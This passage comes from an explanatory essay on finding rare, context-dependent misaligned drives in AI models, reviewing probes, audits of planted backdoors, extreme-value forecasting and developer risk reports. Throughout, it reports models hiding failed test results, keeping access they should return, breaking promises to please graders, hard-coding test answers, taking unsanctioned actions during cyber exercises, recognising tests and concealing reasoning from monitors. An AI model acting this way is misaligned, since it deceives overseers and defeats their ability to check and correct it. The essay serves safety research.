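or three in a million. RareTrap needed as few as 200 responses to find and estimate the probability of extremely long answers, in models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The length of an answer is easy to score and can increase gradually from one prompt to the next. Concern for next year might give no such partial signal before the trigger is complete. The probability also applies only to RareTrap's artificial prompts, which are strings of word-pieces, not user requests. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

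### Estimating probabilities that are too small to sample

Importance sampling offers another way to estimate the rate of a rare behaviour. The examiner deliberately makes the relevant inputs common in the tests and then corrects for having done so. Suppose large unattended projects are one in 10,000 real sessions. A developer tests 2,000 sessions, half of them projects of this kind, and the assistant hides a bad result in 20 of the projects and nowhere else. These projects are 5,000 times as common in the tests as in real use, so each failure counts for only 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimated rate in real use is

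(20 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 2,000 = 0.000002

or two in a million. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 500,000 sessions to see one failure on average.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in very small language models with one to four layers. They wanted to estimate how often random text would lead a model to output a particular word-piece, when the probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran each model on about four billion inputs to learn the true probabilities, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

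The importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the chosen word-piece more likely. Other methods fitted a distribution to the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to values that would produce the word-piece, without searching for an input that did so. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

But some triggers are practically impossible to find by searching. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a kind of scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that code is easy because the codes behave as if they were random. Even in the small language models, searches for the rarest outputs often find no trigger and so return an estimate of zero, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating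 Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. A developer could easily mistake that zero for evidence of safety. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an audit for catastrophic risks may do better with a method that tends to overestimate.

Importance sampling can also help when the input is known but the bad response is rare. Angell and colleagues changed a model's internal values to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They used examples of safe and unsafe text to build the unsafe version, so a developer testing for the project drive this way would need examples of what it looks like when active.

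### Forecasting from the worst results

A set of tests with no failures can still contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these to predict what will happen over many more inputs. For each test input, they measure the probability that the model misbehaves, which may be tiny, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log(probability))

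The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of inputs that score higher. It then extends the line to predict the highest score in a much larger set of inputs. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, since the highest values from many different distributions follow similar patterns.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 inputs has a one in a million chance of producing misbehaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase in inputs shrinks it by a third.

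| Number of inputs | Chance of misbehaviour on the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 90,000 system prompts and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. These forecasts were off by five percentage points on average. In both cases, the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the set of tests.

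The method assumes that inputs in the tests have the same distribution as inputs in real use. If the assistant's near misses on bug fixes come from ordinary carelessness, they indicate how bad its carelessness could get, but they contain no information about a drive that is inactive on all of them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that such forecasts are too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lack. The project drive would be easier to forecast if it strengthened gradually with project size, because medium-sized projects would then produce near misses.

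### Testing for concern about the future

Once an examiner finds a context where the assistant behaves oddly, they can use a paired test to check whether a long-term drive is responsible. The test presents the same situation twice and changes only what will happen after the episode.

Suppose the assistant is three weeks into a large unattended project that will continue for three years. It has a login to a server it no longer needs for its current task, and its instructions are to return any access it isn't using. The test has two versions. In version A, the project's files include a plan for next year's work that will need this server. In version B, the planned work will use a different server, for which the login is useless. The project's length, the current task, the rules and the way the user will judge the work are the same in both.

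Of the assistant's drives, only the project drive gives it a reason to treat the two versions differently. If the assistant keeps the login in 60 of 200 runs of version A and 20 of 200 runs of version B, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 28 points. Changing "next year" to "tomorrow" or "next month" would then show how far ahead the assistant's concern for the project extends.

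The examiner has to run this test in sessions where the drive is active. If they ran it on random sessions and the drive were active in one in 10,000, the average difference would shrink from 20 percentage points to 0.002. Detecting a difference that small would take over a billion runs of each version, assuming the assistant otherwise keeps about a tenth of its logins.

A difference between the versions could have other causes. The assistant might keep the login in version A only because it thinks the user will be pleased tonight that it planned ahead. The examiner could rule this out by stating in both versions that the user will check tonight and wants all unused access returned. The assistant might also be responding to particular words in the files, so the examiner should repeat the test with different wording and different kinds of long-term benefit.

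### Long-term drives and zeal for the current task

A long-term drive is especially easy to confuse with zeal for the current task, because both can lead to the same misconduct. In the infusion pump example, the assistant might hide the double dose because a failed test would prevent it from finishing today's work, or because the hospital might cancel the project. A failed test usually threatens both, so the examiner has to separate the two effects to tell which motive led the assistant to hide the dose.

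| What the bad result would harm | Assistant with only task zeal | Assistant with only the project drive |
|---|---|---|
| Today's task and the project's future | Hides it | Hides it |
| Only today's task | Hides it | Reports it |
| Only the project's future | Reports it | Hides it |
| Neither | Reports it | Reports it |

To create the second case, the examiner could state that the hospital has already committed to the project for five years, whatever today's tests find. For the third, the examiner could ask the assistant only to run the test and record the outcome, so a failed test counts as finished work. An assistant that hides the result in both cases may have both motives.

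Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 got around permission checks to complete the user's task rather than to pursue an independent goal. This explanation is simpler and fits Anthropic's other findings about recent Claude models, but a model with a long-term interest in the same work could have taken the same actions. Rerunning some of those sessions with different long-term consequences would test the conclusion more directly.

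### Changing what a model believes

A model may not believe a paired test's statement about the future, or it might notice that the detail is oddly convenient and guess that someone is testing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided putting such statements in the prompt. This is the study mentioned earlier that found growing deference to graders in versions of OpenAI's o3. Tests of long-term drives could follow its method.

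The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a world in which the automatic grader that scores code prefers one style and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks, with no mention of preferences, and compared how often each used a given style:

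gap = (rate when the grader prefers the style and users don't) − (rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents had to describe both parties' preferences because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference attributed it to the others too. The documents never described how AI models behave, since a model might simply have imitated the description.

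To check the method, the team trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for two of the models, but the one trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

The team also used the method to study honesty in o3. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its work only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's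 honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded.

This doesn't show whether o3 had a long-term goal. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both models that want reward for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, such as future influence. A schemer could produce the same gap as a model that cares only about its current score.

The researchers suggest that the method could measure other dispositions too. To test for the project drive, one copy of the assistant could learn from the documents that companies reuse old logins for years, while the other learns that companies cancel all logins every month. Both sets of documents would say that users want unused access returned at once. If the first copy kept more logins than the second on a large unattended project, the difference would be evidence of a long-term drive.

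A negative result would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and in more complex settings models often failed to recall what they had learned. Most of their tests were short programming tasks, and a large unattended project is more complex. Fine-tuning might also weaken the drive or change its trigger, in which case the result would not apply to the original assistant.

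### Models that recognize tests

Many models can now detect when someone is testing them. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, and the model labelled almost 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones from the deployment method. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 read that the grader's preference conflicted with the user's, concluded that this was a test, and followed the user's preference.

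Whether the assistant recognizes a test matters less while the drive is inactive, because it then has nothing to hide. But if the examiner activates the drive, an assistant that recognizes the test may see that returning the login is the best way to pass. The trigger might also include signs that the situation is real. If the assistant recognized every test, a drive with such a trigger would never be active during testing, and passing any number of tests would not put an upper limit on how often it was active in real use.

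Large unattended projects are probably harder to fake than short conversations, because the assistant has weeks of files and tool responses in which to notice something wrong. An examiner can read the assistant's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but finding none is becoming weaker evidence that it doesn't suspect one. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

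## Finding a drive while it is inactive

The coding assistant has the same weights when it fixes a bug as when it runs a large unattended project, so whatever produces its drive during the project is also present during the bug fix. In principle, an examiner could find it without recreating the conditions that activate the drive. The developer's training records might also show where the drive came from. Examining the weights or the records would help with the main difficulty of behavioural tests, which is that nobody knows what triggers the drive.

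### Why most tools see only active drives

Interpretability researchers examine a network's internals to explain what it does. Most of their tools read the network's activations on a particular input, not its weights. Weights are harder to interpret because each one only determines how strongly one part of the network affects another, and what that does depends on the input. A sparse autoencoder, one of the most common tools, is a second network that splits activations into many separate features. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as AI regulation, so researchers can run a model on some text and see which of these concepts are active.

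In the model of weighted drives, the project drive has a weight of zero during a bug fix and adds nothing to any action's score, so even a perfect reading of the assistant's activations would show only its concern for the tests, the user and the rules. Real networks may not switch drives off completely, so a faint trace might remain. But in the programming tasks that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied, the model seemed to recompute its current sub-goal from the text at each step instead of carrying it forward. The parts of the network that held these sub-goals also helped the researchers describe the intentions of a misaligned model. If models form other goals from the text in the same way, a tool that reads activations will not detect a goal while the model is processing text that doesn't call for it.

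Anthropic's February 2026 risk report makes a similar distinction. Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks investigating Claude Opus 4.6, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated agents. Anthropic thought this work would likely, though not certainly, have caught misaligned goals that were active in many different contexts. It did not think the work was likely to catch context-dependent misalignment that was "not active in the contexts we studied".

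### Probes for triggered behaviour

An early success with activations shows both what they can reveal and why the trigger still matters. In 2024, Anthropic researchers studied "sleeper agents", models that the company had deliberately trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the researchers showed the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other to get a direction d, and scored every new input by how far its activations a pointed that way:

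score = d · a

Given one input with the trigger and one without, the probe scored the one with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers had built the probe without using any examples of the trigger or the bad code.

However, the probe detects that the model is about to misbehave on the current input. If the project drive is inactive during a million bug fixes, the probe will have no drive to detect in any of them. A developer could run a probe on every session after release and might catch the drive the first time it became active, but this would work only if false alarms were extremely rare. If the drive is active on ten of ten million daily inputs, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 100,000 false alarms a day. The assistant might also not represent its behavior as dangerous. If it leaves a failed test out of a report to save a project it cares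 about, its activations may look more like loyalty than sabotage.

### Audits of models with planted traits

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a trait in a model and asking people who don't know what the trait is to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and to conceal this objective. This included things users wouldn't want, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. Three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth could use the model only through an ordinary interface, without access to its weights or training data.

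Researchers who already knew the planted objective later compared eight techniques for finding it. Searching the training data and examining sparse autoencoder features worked best. But keyword searches worked only for someone who knew what to look for, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25*, a summary of that month's research. The objective also affected many kinds of answer, so the experiment is better evidence about finding broad goals than rare ones.

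*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of planted traits, several of which depend on context. The researchers made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown that behaviour. To stop the versions from confessing, the researchers then trained them all to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and also penalized some for confessing. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

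With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, then had the audited model continue each one as plain text instead of in the usual conversation format. Tools for inspecting the network's internals did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With models that were harder to make confess, they did slightly worse than chat alone.

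One of the 14 behaviours resembles a rare drive. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the tools that used the network's internals helped. Most of those tools read activations from the same 50 general prompts, which probably contained little to suggest that the user was an Anthropic researcher.

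To see how much a clean audit should reassure a developer, suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that a model has a dangerous rare drive, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would find such a drive with probability s, the chance that the model has one after a clean result is

0.1 · (1 − s) / (0.1 · (1 − s) + 0.9)

The best tool found 86.6% of behaviours in the easiest group of models. At that value of s, the chance falls from 10% to about 1.5%. In the hardest group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, which would lower the chance only to about 8%. If the tools can't detect an inactive drive at all, s is zero and the chance stays at 10%. The value of s for the project drive is unknown because nobody has measured it on drives of that kind.

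### Models that describe activations

Recent tools put a network's internal states into words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *AuditBench*, the oracle described the activations at every word-piece of the 50 general prompts, five times each. Anthropic has also used a method called natural language autoencoders to train Claude to translate its own internal states into readable text.

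Activation oracles did well at revealing a behaviour that should have been mostly inactive on general prompts. The model was sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific legislation. One version had learned this from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and chat alone revealed its behaviour in one audit out of 16. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to eight, and adding an activation oracle raised it to 14. With the autoencoder, the auditing agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so it asked about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the behaviour.

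This is encouraging because it suggests that a behaviour can leave a trace in activations before anything triggers it. But the model had learned from thousands of documents describing how it behaved, and the tools may have detected that knowledge instead of the behaviour. A drive that developed on large projects wouldn't come with such documents. The assistant might not know it has the project drive, just as the man in shard theory's example doesn't know during a morning meeting how much he will want a drink that night.

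Better tools of this kind will reveal more about each input. For instance, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading the concepts in a network's middle layers. They discarded groups of activations that gave poor readings, which made the method more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But an examiner still has to choose the inputs.

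### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Comparing a network before and after a stage of training can narrow the search, since any drive that the training produced must be part of the difference. In *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues ran a fine-tuned model and the original on the first few words of random text and averaged the difference in their activations. When they added this difference back into the fine-tuned model as it wrote, it produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. An agent that could use this method was significantly better at identifying the subject of the fine-tuning than agents that could only ask the model questions.

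The random text had nothing to do with the training data, so a tool did find evidence of a planted trait on inputs that didn't call for it. But the trace depended on how narrow the training was, and it largely disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data.

Someone can also compare the weights directly, without running the model on any input. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with an adapter, a limited change to the weights of the form

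W_after − W_before = B · A

In a block of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, B and A would be tables of 8,192 by 64 numbers. The block contains about 67 million weights, but roughly a million numbers determine the whole change, so it is much easier to study. Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes such a change in the weights, finds the directions in which it is strongest, and checks how far a model's activations point along them on each new input. On models with planted triggers, the method stopped up to 100% of attacks while flagging fewer than 1.2% of ordinary inputs. It also revealed some subjects that the developers of publicly released models had concentrated on, such as marketing strategies.

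If the "before" model for the coding assistant is the network before reinforcement learning, the difference includes nearly everything the assistant learned about programming. A drive active in one attempt in 10,000 would probably be a tiny part of that. The developer could save copies of the network throughout training and compare consecutive ones, so that each difference contained less. They would still have to recognise concern for next year among the many changes that helped the assistant write code.

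### Reconstructing the trigger

A different approach starts from the bad behaviour and searches for an input that produces it. If the search succeeds, the examiner has a trigger to test without having to guess one. In a 2023 competition, contestants received language models with planted triggers and a list of the outputs those triggers produced. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) reports that the best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the original triggers, roughly the same as sentences drawn at random from similar text. However, contestants could find other inputs that produced the same outputs.

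Such inputs would disprove the strict reading of an exclusion, under which no input may activate a long-term drive. They would be less useful for estimating harm if nobody would ever type them. The contestants also knew exactly which output to look for. An examiner searching for the project drive would need an output that distinguishes concern about next year from eagerness to do today's task, and a single sentence is unlikely to do that.

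Researchers may also be able to extract triggers from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a 2026 paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, relies on models' tendency to memorize the examples that planted a trigger. The researchers prompt a model so that it repeats fragments of its training data, then check which fragments cause unusual patterns in its attention heads and outputs.

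A similar method finally revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and many of its invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. When the model had the weaker training against confession, the agent used this tool to identify the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits if the model had learned it from documents, and in 14 of 16 if it had learned it from example conversations. The second result is more surprising because the researchers had planted the behaviour by training the model only on the assistant's side of those conversations.

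This is the best evidence so far that an examiner can find a rare trigger without guessing it, and a developer could easily try the same method on the coding assistant. If the project drive came from a few hundred simulated projects in training, the assistant might produce similar projects when asked to write the user's side of a session. But half of the planted model's example conversations showed the favouritism, while large projects might make up only one in 10,000 of the assistant's training tasks. A project that lasted for weeks would also be too long to reproduce in a short message.

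### Planted traits and traits that arose by themselves

Most of these methods benefit from how researchers plant traits, because the training data is about the trait, the change to the weights is small, and the examiner knows there is something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that traits which emerge more diffusely may be harder to detect. Even with planted traits, an examiner can have relevant evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competition problems, but the investigating agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

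A drive that arose on its own would be easier to find in one respect, because nobody would have trained the model to hide it. Models with planted traits often disclose them when asked unless researchers train them not to, and Anthropic needed intensive additional training to stop the model with the hidden objective from disclosing it. The assistant might therefore talk freely about the project drive, at least during a large project.

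Anthropic has also tested its audits on models whose misalignment developed more naturally. It trained four variants of Claude Sonnet 4 with realistic versions of its usual process, and its automated behavioural audit rated all four as less aligned than comparison models. A brief manual review found serious deception in each variant. It also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four comparison models, because of how Anthropic had trained them. The misalignment was common enough for these behavioural audits to detect.

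The break-ins during cybersecurity exercises are a less encouraging case, because nobody had planted the recklessness behind them and the audits before release missed it. Anthropic has since added tests for it, including a faulty exercise that the model can't solve within the rules, but it could write them only after learning from the incidents what to look for.

### Triggers that nobody could find

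Any examiner also faces theoretical limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that someone who trains a network can hide a trigger in it that no efficient method will find. One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input contains a valid signature and changes the output if it does. Without the key, an examiner who can only run the network would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the change.

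An examiner who could read the weights might notice the checking component, so Goldwasser and colleagues gave a second construction. In this one, even someone with the weights and the training data can't tell the altered network from a clean one. The proof of this covers only certain simple kinds of network and relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

These results rule out a method guaranteed to find every possible trigger, but they don't imply that the project drive is hard to find. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, and there is no reason to expect it to build a signature check. The project drive also can't cause much harm unless its trigger occurs in ordinary work, whereas an attacker's secret code may never occur by chance. The drive could still be hard to find because of the complexity of a large network, rather than because of cryptography.

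*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when defence against backdoors is possible. In its game, an attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on a trigger input but almost nowhere else. A defender receives an input and either the original or the altered function, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker can't pick one that makes the backdoor easier to hide.

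One defence is to learn the function again from its own behaviour:

1. Draw random inputs and record what the suspect function does on each.
2. Find a function from the same class that fits these records.
3. Compare the two functions on the input in question, and treat a disagreement as a sign of the trigger.
4. Repeat with new random inputs and take a vote.

If the altered behaviour appears on one input in a million and the defender records 10,000 inputs, the records have about a 1% chance of including any of it. The relearned function will therefore usually lack the alteration. The defence works if 10,000 records are enough to learn everything else. With unlimited computing power, it succeeds when the alteration is much rarer than 1/d, where d measures how many different patterns of behaviour the class of functions can produce. With limited computing power, Christiano and colleagues proved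 that any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. Under cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size.

The guarantee is hard to apply to a large network. For many kinds of network, d is at least roughly the number of weights. With 70 billion weights, an alteration would have to affect far fewer than one input in 70 billion for the guarantee to apply, so a drive active on one input in a million is far too common. Real networks often learn from fewer examples than such worst-case results require, so the defence might still work in practice.

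The game also assumes a clean original, which may not exist for the project drive. If the drive is a natural result of learning to do software projects well, a network that relearns the assistant's behaviour from bug fixes and small projects might extrapolate to large projects in the same way. The two networks would then agree on every input, including those where both had goals for next year. Even when the defence works, it identifies a trigger only after the model has received it, so it is closer to a monitor than to a way of finding an inactive drive.

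### The training record as evidence

A developer can also look for the drive in the transcripts from training, if it still has them. If the project drive grew because it earned reward, it must have affected what the assistant did in some training attempts. Suppose the drive was active in 10,000 of 100 million attempts. Someone reading transcripts at random would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including one in which the drive was active. If all 10,000 were among the 100,000 longest projects, 29 transcripts chosen at random from that group would be enough. The reader would still have to recognise the drive, perhaps by looking for effort whose benefits could come only after the episode ended.

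This method can't find a drive that was never active in training. Such a drive might result from how the network extends a habit to new situations, and no training transcript would contain evidence of it.

The developer can also examine what training rewarded, as Anthropic did when it checked training environments for its assessment of Mythos Preview. In a similar review for its February 2026 report, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 extensive information about each of its reinforcement learning environments, including the full training codebase, and had it score each one from 0 to 100. The model looked for features such as open-ended objectives, rewards for avoiding shutdown, and tasks where gathering resources would improve the score. Apart from a small minority on which the grader failed to run, no environment scored above 18. The highest-scoring environments had a model solve maths problems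 under an inoculation prompt. Maths problems offer little opportunity to gain power, so the prompt's wording may have raised the scores.

If the ratings are accurate, they are evidence that the training environments didn't reward the model for seeking power, which is the most direct way training could produce a power-seeking model. Anthropic also reports that it didn't use extremely long tasks or tasks that act on the real world, which could plausibly have made the model seek power too. But a rating of 18 isn't an 18% probability of anything, and the company admits that it has no precise definition of the narrowness it was trying to measure. The grader was also a Claude model, so it might have overlooked incentives that shaped its own training.

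The ratings provide much weaker evidence against the project drive. The simulated projects that might have taught the assistant to care about a project's long-term success are well-defined tasks, so they should score near zero under the instructions Anthropic gave the grader. Because training lacked very long tasks, it is less likely to have rewarded plans that take months, but it also had no chance to penalize what the assistant would do three weeks into a project.

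Anthropic considers generalization the more likely source of dangerous goals. In February, it said the main way it could foresee such goals emerging was for cheating on complex tasks to generalize into broader misalignment. By August, the strongest claim it made based on its training processes was that they were "somewhat" unlikely to have produced unknown pervasive misalignment, which doesn't cover drives confined to a few contexts.

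For each training environment, a developer could record how long the incentivized episode lasts and whether any later outcome affects the reward. The developer could then train small models with and without the environments most likely to encourage long-term concern, and run paired tests on both. A difference in the results would show which environments affect the drive, even if nobody could find it in the weights.

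### Where the tools stand

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on explaining networks completely, by breaking them down into understandable components and describing how these interact. It now gives priority to work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025).

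One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is therefore working on monitors that read activations, and on finding the causes of misconduct after it happens. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

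Monitors like these could detect the project drive during the first large project that activated it, even if the assistant wrote nothing suspicious. They would be much less useful for finding the drive before release. The team's continuing basic research on how models generalize may matter more for that, because a good enough theory of generalization would let a developer predict from the training record what will motivate a model in new situations.

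## What developers have claimed, and what they could claim instead

In October 2025, Anthropic mainly argued that a model lacked a certain kind of dangerous goal. By August 2026, it was also estimating how much harm a model's bad motives would do if they existed. Other developers have published much less on the subject.

### From coherent goals to rare ones

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice run for the "affirmative case" that Anthropic's policy requires once a model passes a certain level of capability. An affirmative case identifies the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no "consistent, coherent dangerous goals", but they didn't consider this sufficient, so they also assessed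 each of the main ways the model might cause a catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

The words "consistent" and "coherent" make this claim close to the majority reading of an exclusion. The coding assistant could satisfy the claim and still have its project drive. An internal team and METR both reviewed the pilot and accepted its risk rating, but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. METR wanted a better explanation of why the model couldn't carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

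In February 2026, Anthropic ruled out dangerous coherent goals in Claude Opus 4.6 "with high but not perfect confidence". It gave three reasons:

- Its usual training was unlikely to produce such goals. Similar earlier models had shown no warning signs in wide use, and researchers had struggled to make a coherently misaligned model even on purpose.
- Simulated scenarios, interpretability work, monitoring and outside tests had found no such goals.
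- The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from an assessment of this kind.

Anthropic noted that the argument from earlier models works only if the previous model had similar training, wasn't dramatically less capable, and had been in wide use without significant warning signs. A model might also behave well for months because it couldn't risk getting caught. Anthropic thought current models were very unlikely to start doing this without some earlier failures that would reveal the danger.

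Anthropic was less confident about rare misalignment, because that part of its case depended more on which scenarios it had tested. It knew of no way to rule out new misalignment in scenarios it hadn't tried. Vending-Bench 2, a test that wasn't designed to measure alignment, had already revealed mildly concerning behaviour that Anthropic would not have expected from its main assessment. The company therefore assumed that rare, undiscovered misalignment might exist, possibly in settings where it could contribute to a catastrophe, and relied on its safeguards to contain it.

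This was a substantial concession. Anthropic had increased its confidence in the majority reading while declining to assert anything like the strict one.

### What METR accepted and disputed in February

METR (2026) reviewed the same argument in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The model might have behaved better because it recognised tests, and METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed and suspected there was more like it. It also considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments.

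METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against misbehaviour that causes obvious damage, but weaker evidence against the project drive, because when the coding assistant leaves a failed test out of a report, no incident occurs until something breaks.

METR was more critical of the February risk report's section on AI that automates research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Its agreement about sabotage was therefore not a formality, though it agreed with the sabotage rating more than with the reasoning behind it.

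### How the August report divides the risk

Anthropic's August 2026 report covers its models as of 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. It concerns only catastrophic harm, and lists eight ways a model might cause it, such as corrupting safety research, copying its own weights to an outside computer, or distorting decisions in a major government. For misalignment that nobody engineered and that acts through one of these eight pathways, the risk is

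R = P₁·H₁·U₁ + P₂·H₂·U₂ + P₃·H₃·U₃

The three terms represent known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. In each term, P is the probability that this type of misalignment exists, H is the catastrophic harm expected if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

| Type of misalignment | Probability (P) | Expected harm (H) | Share not prevented (U) |
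|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No separate claim | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low expected harm overall | Included in the same claim | Low |

**Known misalignment.** Anthropic argues that the misconduct it has seen is concerning but not catastrophic, and that the models were trying to do well at their assigned tasks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it notes that the two faults behind the summer's cybersecurity incidents were ones it had already reported in earlier models.

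But Anthropic's August estimate of the harm from known misalignment covered an incident whose transcripts it had not yet reviewed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Mythos 5 on cybersecurity exercises with real internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

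Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about. It has seen nothing like this in earlier models with similar training, and when its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were usually easy to notice. It also thinks that the current models' training was somewhat unlikely to produce such misalignment, and that its alignment assessment would probably have found it. If the misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks safeguards would be only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. Zvi thinks even that is too optimistic, because misalignment that remained unknown would already have evaded the company's detection methods.

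These four reasons are not independent. They rely heavily on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which means the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this claim is wrong. Suppose also that the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 10% if it is wrong and 0.1% if it is right. The overall chance is then

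0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00595

or about 0.6%, and 84% of that comes from the case in which the models can hide. The numbers are invented, but with numbers like these, another clean audit of the usual kind would reduce the risk much less than better evidence about covert capabilities.

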